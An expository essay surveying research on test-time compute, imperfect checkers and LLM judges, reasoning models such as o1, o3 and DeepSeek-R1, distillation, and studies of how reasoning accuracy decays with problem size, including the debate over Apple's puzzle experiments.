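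The ceiling is lowest on the problems where many attempts should help most, so a weaker model needs a more reliable checker. When p is 0.01%, ten thousand attempts give 63% coverage. But if the tests accept just one wrong solution in a thousand, only 9% of the solutions that pass will be right. To raise that share to 50%, the tests could accept no more than about one wrong solution in ten thousand, which is the same as the model's own success rate.

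Stroebl and colleagues tested real models on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to decide which solutions were correct. Across several model families, weaker models consistently had a higher share of wrong solutions among those that passed the original tests. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The researchers point out that they would have missed this gap if they had also graded the solutions with the original tests. In their software experiment, Brown and colleagues did use the same tests to select and grade attempts, so their 56% is coverage, and a user without those tests would have had a lower success rate.

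If wrong programs do damage, it can be better to stop early. When the harm from a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. Easy tasks tend to pass within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong.

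Iyengar found that the HumanEval tests accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions from weak models than from strong ones. Across 17 models, the share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their ceiling depends on a different measure, the share of accepted solutions that are wrong. Weak models do worse on that measure because they produce many more wrong solutions. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its errors. About 12% of its accepted solutions are then wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its errors, only about 3% of its accepted solutions are wrong.

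The strength of the objection depends on the checker. Stroebl and colleagues trace most of the effect to tasks with poor tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts no false proofs of the theorem it is given, so the ceiling doesn't arise there. Wrongly accepted answers also matter little when there are few attempts. Iyengar proved that they can lower the success rate after N attempts by at most N × f, where f is the fraction of wrong answers the checker accepts. With ten attempts and tests that accept one wrong solution in a thousand, the loss is at most one percentage point.

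Most questions come with neither proofs nor tests, so developers often ask other language models to judge the answers. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight such judges on answers by a 70B Llama model to MATH-500. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final score hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and using nine verdicts added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from.

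Tests that a model writes itself can fail in the same way, and adding more of them does not correct a misunderstanding of the problem. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined cases in which such tests rested on a false premise. With 64 candidate programs to choose from, going from 5 tests to 30 barely changed how often a wrong program was chosen when a correct one was available on HumanEval's extended version, and changed it only modestly on MBPP.

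### More attempts or more training

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend more on attempts or on training. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this choice in a mathematical model simple enough to analyse with formulas. In the model, a trained predictor estimates a number from a list of inputs. It makes k guesses, scattered at random around its best estimate, and a judge favours the guesses closest to its own estimate.

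If the judge's estimate is near the truth, the error keeps falling as k grows. If the estimate is far enough off, the error falls at first and then rises, because with more guesses to choose from, the judge can pick one closer to its wrong estimate. The best number of attempts is then finite. Halder and Pehlevan saw the same pattern when the 8B Llama answered grade-school problems and a 7B model with a simple prompt judged its answers.

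With a perfect judge that always takes the closest of k guesses, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the number of guesses cuts it to a quarter. Once training data are plentiful, adding more helps less than adding guesses. More data improve the estimate at the centre of the guesses, but only selection removes the random scatter around it. The advantage of extra guesses shrinks as the task gets noisier. Halder and Pehlevan conclude that extra attempts are the better use of resources when the judge is good and the task is easy enough.

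This fits the experiments, but it doesn't settle how to divide a real budget. The calculation compares equal percentage increases in attempts and data, without accounting for how much of the budget each would use. The case most favourable to extra attempts also assumes a checker that already has the correct answer.

### Research tasks with a visible score

RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, comes close to providing such a judge, because an agent can usually see its score as it works. Joel Becker (2026), in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, recalls that METR's researchers thought the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They expected scores to level off quickly as the number of attempts grew. The improvement seemed to slow slightly between 12 and 20 attempts, but when they collected more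 data, scores kept rising.

Part of this is guaranteed, because keeping the best of several scores can never make the result worse, and any small improvement counts on a task with a continuous score. METR was surprised by how steadily the gains continued for models that looked so inept.

A single long attempt, however, typically did level off. Becker notes that a simple program could avoid this by running many short attempts in turn and keeping the highest-scoring solution. Perhaps an agent soon exhausts its first approach, while a fresh start can lead it to another. Becker expects this method to suit experiments where it helps to try many options that each take few resources, and says that METR does not yet know which kinds of task it fails on.

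The visible score replaces judgement that a researcher would otherwise have to use, as do the tests in SWE-bench and the proof checker in the Lean experiments. None of these checkers is clever in itself, but people had to understand each problem well enough to say exactly what would count as solving it. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible text some chance, however small, would reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. That includes a machine typing at random, which would depend entirely on the checker to identify correct solutions. A weak language model is far better than random typing because it produces good solutions often enough to find, but its results with a checker still measure the model and the checker together.

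## Models trained to reason at length: o1, DeepSeek-R1 and their small copies

Developers can also use a checker during training. For reasoning models, a program checks the model's attempts at practice problems, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempts. The trained model then answers new questions without a checker.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

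OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 9% of the AIME 2024 problems with one answer and 13% with a majority vote among 64. o1 solved 74% with one answer, 83% with a vote among 64, and 93% when a scoring model ranked 1,000 answers. A single answer from o1 was far more accurate than a vote among 64 from GPT-4o, and voting added more points to o1's score than to GPT-4o's.

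OpenAI plotted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and separately against the compute used for answering. Both plots were close to straight lines on a logarithmic compute scale, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. These gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, and their size depends on the test. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, voting among 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

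A checker could still raise a reasoning model's score a great deal. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points by selecting its submissions carefully, and would have averaged 156 by selecting them at random. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

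In December 2024, ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of reasoning, tried an early version of OpenAI's next model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle requires working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles at its ordinary budget and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. With the larger budget, the system made 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of 6, while the token counts work out to about 56,000 per attempt in both cases. The additional 12 points therefore came from parallel scaling, which raised the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people.

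ARC Prize drew a strong conclusion about quality: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Years of low scores from ever larger models suggest this, but they don't show how GPT-4 would do with a thousand attempts per puzzle. OpenAI had also trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Even at the higher budget, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the public puzzles, although people find them straightforward. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* calls the earlier one o3-preview.

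### How DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length

OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The most informative part of the paper covers a preliminary model, R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to continue text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

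Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, and a program rewarded those whose final answer was correct or whose code passed the tests. (A second reward, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, doesn't affect the argument.) The procedure then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

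Training made the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about 3.9, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question.

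R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer over 10,400 training steps, until its reasoning ran to thousands of tokens, even though the reward didn't favour long answers or any particular method. This is probably because answers that include a check are right somewhat more often, so training reinforces checking along with everything else in the successful answers. Backtracking and trying another route were probably reinforced in the same way. DeepSeek counted words such as "mistake", "verify" and "check" and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. In one transcript, the model stops in the middle of some algebra and starts again from the original equation. OpenAI says o1 similarly learned to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler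 ones and change its approach.

During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and a majority vote raised it to 86.7%. On MATH, accuracy quickly reached 90% or more on the easier levels and climbed more slowly from about 55% to 90% on the hardest. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the length limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, so the old limit had evidently been limiting the model's accuracy. The reasoning may not all have come from this training, however. DeepSeek notes that V3-Base was already trained on a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing answers by OpenAI's models.

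The finished R1, which also learned from example transcripts and went through further rounds of training, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. On 366 problems from other 2024 competitions, it solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens, using fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens, and a vote among 16 of its answers hardly helped, although together they used more tokens than R1. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on one another. But R1 and GPT-4o are also built on different base models. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024 against GPT-4o's 9.3%, so a good part of R1's lead over GPT-4o has a cause other than longer reasoning.

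### Practice against imitation

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason this well by itself. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science. It trained a second copy, without reinforcement learning, to reproduce 800,000 examples generated with R1. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The table gives the percentages of problems solved by these two models, smaller distilled models, R1 and GPT-4o.

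| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, majority vote | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 60.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
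| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

A single answer from the distilled 32B model was more accurate than a majority vote among 64 answers from the 32B model trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that R1, with its much larger base model, learned ways of reasoning that the 32B model could use but had not learned through its own reinforcement learning. Similarly, Bostrom's person with scrap paper can carry out a computation that they couldn't have devised.

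Training on a transcript also gives the model a token to learn from at thousands of positions, while reinforcement learning gives it one score for the whole answer. Longer reinforcement learning training might therefore have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek concludes that small models would need enormous compute to learn through reinforcement learning and might still fall short of distillation.

Some models did not benefit from longer thinking. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but tended to become repetitive, and their accuracy on AIME did not meaningfully improve. This is fairly direct evidence that longer thinking helps only a model that is already good enough. Size alone doesn't set the threshold, since reinforcement learning did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. After this training,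 it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-trained version. Alibaba had released Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 appeared, so it can't have learned its reasoning from o1's output.

Extra attempts can help a small model a lot once it has learned to reason. With a vote over 64 answers, the distilled 7B model scored slightly higher on AIME than R1 did with one answer. The vote needed no checker, but if the two models' answers were about equally long, the 64 answers used roughly 12 times as much computation as R1's one. The small models compare less well on GPQA. The 1.5B model solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on GPQA, presumably because learning to reason about mathematics does not teach a model facts about chemistry.

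### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

Also in January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) looked for the simplest way to make a model reason at length. They collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write out its reasoning on each, and discarded the questions that two Qwen models could already solve. From the rest they chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly written. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on 1,000 questions chosen at random gave 36.7%, and training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, little better than the chosen thousand.

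The researchers then controlled how long the model reasoned. To cut its reasoning short, they inserted the special marker that normally ends it. To prolong the reasoning, they blocked the marker and added the word "Wait", after which the model often rechecked its work. In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then finds the third after "Wait" is added. Forcing the model to continue raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 problems to 17.

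The gain levelled off at six forced continuations, and forcing too many could send the model into repetitive loops. The model was also limited by its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When the prompt allowed up to 512 steps of reasoning, the answers to 12 of the 30 problems exceeded the window, and the score dropped sharply.

When Muennighoff and colleagues let the model write freely and kept only answers below a certain length, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. Their explanation is that short answers tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain more errors and backtracking. More thinking can help on a given problem even though the model thinks longest about the problems it is most likely to get wrong.

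Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to reason in its original training and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. Their view is supported by the fact that a thousand solutions can hardly teach much new mathematics. But the 32B model distilled from R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, also without reinforcement learning. It trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, yet increasing s1's examples from 1,000 to 59,000 had barely helped, so the teacher may matter more than the number of examples. Gemini, s1's teacher, scored 60.0% and R1 scored 79.8%, and each student scored a little below its teacher. If that pattern is general, the student is learning more than the habit of thinking longer.

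### New ability or better use of the old

Reinforcement learning gives a model no teacher to copy, so it is less clear what new abilities the model could gain from it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then solved more when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, a 32B base model solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern on programming and on problems with pictures.

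They conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find, but less able to find some of the rarer ones. On AIME 2024, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. In one training run, accuracy with a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage with 256 attempts fell. The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, although this comparison used only two problems. A model distilled from R1, by contrast, had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. On this view, the reasoning it learned from R1 was already present, though rare, in R1's much larger base model.

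One possible reason is the way advantages are calculated. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include a success only about 0.16% of the time. Otherwise all 16 fail and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues this and adds that the model needs some outside structure before it can learn from rewards on such problems. As the title indicates, its remedy is a curriculum, which usually means training a model on easier problems before harder ones. Practice on easier problems could raise the model's chance of solving a hard one enough for it to start earning rewards.

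In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training continues long enough. Coverage fell during Yue and colleagues' training run, which suggests otherwise, but they did not test much longer training and left open whether the trained model would eventually overtake the base model. They also suggest that better exploration, or tasks where the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities.

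Another reply concerns what coverage should count as a success. Wen and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), argue that such training does promote correct reasoning, and propose a version of pass@k that considers the chain of thought as well as the answer. Their objection is a strong one for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time, and a base model has more chances to be lucky than a trained one because its answers vary more.

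Luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. They found sound reasoning in the base model's solutions to five of the six problems they could judge, and in the trained model's solutions to four of six. The sample is small, but the pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

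In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, published in October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues studied which tokens the training changes. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using 120 AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.0% and the trained model 19.3%. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the answer, but the trained model's choice is used wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differ. This happened at about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's, compared with about 3,200 for the base model.

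The trained model begins nearly every answer with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at predetermined kinds of places lowered its score to 4.5%. Under another rule for inserting "Wait", all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes the word about six times per answer. Inserting "Wait" had helped in s1, but there it was inserted only when a model that had already learned to reason was about to stop. Zhang and colleagues think that reinforcement learning may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong. They also tried making the base model's likely text even likelier. That helped a little on MATH-500 and not consistently on AIME, so the training does more than increase the probability of text the base model already favored.

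With 256 attempts per problem, the base and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems at least once, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The hybrid solved 67.5%, but its lead over the base model is within the margin of error, and it has to run both models for every token. Zhang and colleagues say this doesn't prove that reinforcement learning creates new lines of reasoning. It does suggest that a model can gain accuracy without losing as much variety as usual.

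The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Almost any solution will turn up given enough attempts, so the more important question is how many attempts the training saves. The saving was modest in the models that Yue and Zhang studied, which supports the view that the training mostly made better use of abilities the models already had. They did not test DeepSeek's far larger base model in this way.

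### Thinking longer as a learned skill

This dispute affects whether time can replace quality, because the training improves a model partly by enabling it to use more time. A base model that stops after 3,000 tokens, or repeats itself when it continues, gains little from a budget of 30,000. Giving it the trained model's budget therefore doesn't isolate the effect of time, and limiting both models to a short budget hides most of what the trained model learned.

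The table shows roughly how many attempts the base model needs to match the trained model's coverage, estimated from Zhang and colleagues' figures. I interpolated between the published points, and the last column adjusts for the trained model's answers being twice as long.

| Attempts by trained model | Coverage (%) | Attempts needed by base model | Exchange rate in attempts | Exchange rate in tokens |
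|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 13 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 39.4 | 41 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 51.9 | 122 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 61.4 | 251 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With a perfect checker, training helped less than doubling the token budget, and at the largest budgets the base model needed fewer tokens to reach the same score. However, these models were small and gained only modestly from training, and lucky answers inflate the base model's score. Training could be equivalent to a far larger increase in token budget for R1-Zero, whose AIME score rose fivefold.

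The training helped much more when there was no checker. Averaged over the 120 problems, a majority vote among 16 answers from the base model was right 16.7% of the time, while a single answer from the trained model was right 19.3% of the time and used about an eighth of the tokens. The base model produces right answers often enough but doesn't favour them over its wrong ones. Reinforcement learning used a checker on thousands of practice problems to train the model to favour some of its own lines of reasoning over others, and it still does so without the checker.

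## Arithmetic and logic problems of growing size

In the experiments on competition mathematics, a "hard" problem was usually one that a model often got wrong, which makes it difficult to say what extra thinking contributes. Some researchers therefore use problems that they can lengthen, such as adding up a list of numbers. A longer list requires more steps, but the rules stay the same. Mathematicians have also proved results about which problems of this kind a model can solve with and without writing out intermediate steps.

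### What written steps add in theory

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process every position in a text at the same time. But a transformer's layers limit how many steps it can take in sequence before each token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that how much a model gains by writing tokens before it answers depends on how fast the number of those tokens grows with n, the length of the input.

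| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log n | At most those that need very little memory (proportional to log n) |
| About n | At least all those that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

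A transformer can carry out t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. The proof assumes that the transformer stores its numbers with slightly more digits as the text gets longer. The positive results also assume an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier text, and a small change to the usual design. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a little extra writing seems to add almost nothing.

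A simple example is finding the parity of a string of bits, which means deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so the model must use every bit. Someone reading 1, 0, 1, 1 can keep a running answer (odd, odd, even, odd), and each update needs only the previous answer and the next bit. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't find the parity of arbitrarily long strings without writing out intermediate steps if it stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real systems do. This holds even if the width of the layers grows as a fixed power of the string's length, n. With about n written steps, a fixed number of layers is enough. More generally, T written steps are enough to compute anything that a circuit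 of T logic gates can, because the model can write down each gate's output and look it up later.

The limit on parity depends on precision being fixed at a set number of bits. If precision can grow slightly with n, a transformer can count all the ones in parallel, and in Li and colleagues' experiments a single layer was enough for parity. Tracking five objects through n shuffles is harder. Li and colleagues proved that, if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single pass for every n, even with the extra precision. Running many copies in parallel and taking a vote doesn't help either, because the vote adds only about one sequential step.

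Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on the shuffling task. The models solved it well when they wrote out steps, but otherwise their accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, no better than guessing among five objects. Written steps also give a model more to learn from in training. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results without being able to read them back, and those models did much worse. What the model writes also matters. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote only a row of dots did no better than one that answered immediately.

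Longer thinking can therefore provide something a wider model can't, though a deeper model can provide some of it. Combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, and then the pairs in pairs, takes about ten rounds for a thousand shuffles, so a model with many layers could in principle handle quite long lists at once. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for finding the output of an arbitrary circuit, where the number of layers would have to keep growing with the circuit's depth. All these proofs concern what a transformer could do with suitable parameters, which training may not find.

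### Five sizes of model on four tasks

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured what trained models actually achieve. They tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7, 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters, on four tasks:

- add up n whole numbers between 0 and 100
- find the number at a given position in a list of n numbers
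- decide whether a string of about n brackets, of three kinds, is correctly nested
- give the parity of n bits

The length n ran from 2 to 500, with 100 random problems for each task and length. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong.

On each task, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as the problem got longer:

p(n) = floor + (start − floor) × e^(−n/ν).

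The number ν, which we can call the decay scale, measures how long a problem the model can handle. If success starts at 100% and the floor is zero, success falls to 37% when n equals ν and to 14% when n is 2ν. On addition, ν rose from 26.4 for the smallest model to 363.5 for the largest. It grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so doubling the model's size let it handle lists about 1.6 times as long.

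We would expect accuracy to fall exponentially as the list grows if a model had the same small chance of making an error at every number. On that assumption, the 1.5B model makes an error that spoils the final answer on about 3.7% of the numbers it adds, and the 70B model on about 0.27%. Greater reliability at each step would be enough to explain the larger model's advantage, even if both models use the same method.

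The table gives the decay scales at the recommended sampling setting. For each task, it uses whichever of Laber and colleagues' two statistical fits better predicted held-out results. The last column gives the fitted length of a correct answer for a list of about 120 numbers.

| Model | Addition | Finding a position | Brackets | Parity | Tokens per correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 26 | 75 | 27 | 25 | 15,300 |
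| 7B | 67 | 202 | 42 | 81 | 3,300 |
| 14B | 131 | 615 | 39 | 57 | 11,600 |
| 32B | 212 | 287 | 45 | 42 | 4,500 |
| 70B | 363 | 679 | 34 | 103 | 9,000 |
| Power of model size | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.25 | no clear trend |

The benefit of size is much clearer on addition than on the other tasks. Brackets and parity are yes-or-no questions, so a model can be right half the time by guessing. On long bracket strings, the larger models fell to about 50%, while the smaller ones fell close to zero because they often failed to give an answer. If the fit allows each model its own accuracy floor, there is little sign that larger models stay reliable on longer inputs, since the uncertainty ranges for both exponents include zero. A fit with one shared floor gives an exponent of 0.69 for both tasks but predicts the results less well. Even on the position-finding task, the 14B model handled longer lists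 than the 32B.

The parity results also show that trained models fall far short of what transformers can do in theory. A small transformer with suitable parameters could find the parity of a string of any length by writing out the running answer. The 70B model could write up to 75,000 tokens, yet its decay scale was only about 100 bits.

Model size had no consistent effect on the number of tokens in a correct answer. Laber and colleagues suggest that a task requires a certain number of operations whatever the model's size, or that training rewards correct answers but not short ones. Their models differ in more than size, since the 70B model comes from the Llama family and the others from Qwen. Within this group, though, the larger models made fewer mistakes but used about as many tokens to reach a correct answer as the smaller ones.

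### The exchange rate for adding numbers

The addition results are regular enough to estimate how much compute the 1.5B model would need to match the 70B model through repeated attempts. The estimate assumes that a perfect checker picks out any correct sum, and that success starts at 100% and falls towards zero. It also assumes that both models write answers of the same length, so one attempt by the 1.5B model uses about a 47th as much compute as one by the 70B model. The table is an illustration based on the fitted curves, and nobody has run this experiment.

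| Numbers to add | 70B, one attempt | 1.5B, one attempt | Attempts the 1.5B model needs to match | Its compute, relative to the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 3 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 87% | 15% | 13 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 76% | 2.3% | 62 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 44% | 0.001% | 50,000 | 1,060 |

The small model needs less compute than the large one to add up a short list of numbers. The two need the same amount at about 91 numbers, and at 300 the small model needs a thousand times as much. For long lists, the ratio of the small model's compute to the large model's doubles with roughly every 20 additional numbers. The small model doesn't suddenly become unable to do the task at any length, but the compute it needs soon becomes impractical.

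The figures for 300 numbers are the least certain. With 100 problems per length, Laber and colleagues could not observe a success rate of one in 86,000, so that value comes entirely from extending the curve. The assumption of equal lengths also favours the small model, whose correct sums of 300 numbers are two to three times as long as the large model's according to the fits. And the natural checker for a sum is a program that adds, which would make both models unnecessary. (Parity would make a worse example, because a perfect checker would let any model find the answer by its second guess.)

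The small model would do far better if it could check its work along the way. It adds ten numbers correctly 68% of the time. If it split the 300 numbers into 30 lists of ten, checked each subtotal and then added the subtotals in the same way, it would need 34 short sums. Counting retries, that comes to about 50 short attempts, or slightly more because the subtotals are larger numbers. Together they would use less compute than a single attempt by the 70B model on the whole list. The enormous exchange rate comes from requiring the small model to get everything right in one unchecked run. Splitting the problem avoids this, but someone has to know how to split it and how to check the parts.

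### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple drew a more sweeping conclusion from a similar experiment. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each additional disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

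Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They gave both models in each pair the same total number of tokens, so the non-reasoning model could make more attempts. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Neither kind solved any large puzzles, however many tokens it used.

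On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to about the point where their accuracy collapsed, and then wrote less, although most were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how well thinking scales with difficulty. But if a model stops early, its failure doesn't show what it would have achieved by continuing. The stronger evidence for a limit is that additional attempts didn't help.

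On both the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, models that were given the solution procedure and only had to follow it still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This suggests that the difficulty lay at least partly in carrying out a long series of steps, not just in working out what to do.

### Impossible puzzles, output limits and small errors

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and later said the piece was a joke and contained many mistakes, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Its most damaging point was still correct. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the Apple study had counted the models as failing on those puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles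 from a revised version, but replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room for their answers or stopped early to avoid doing so. One broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution with a note that it was keeping the answer from getting too long. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the revised Apple paper leaves out anything larger. But the models also failed at eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggested that models misjudge how much they can write. However, the first wrong move on eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255, long before length could have been a problem.

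A less dramatic explanation is that small errors add up. The AI Alignment Forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticizes the Apple researchers for overlooking such mundane possibilities. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, it completes the puzzle with seven disks in 28% of attempts, with eight in 8% and with nine in 0.6%. Success seems to collapse suddenly when graphed against the number of disks only because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

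*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks were labelled in random order, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, in the way the paper's formula for accumulating random errors predicts.

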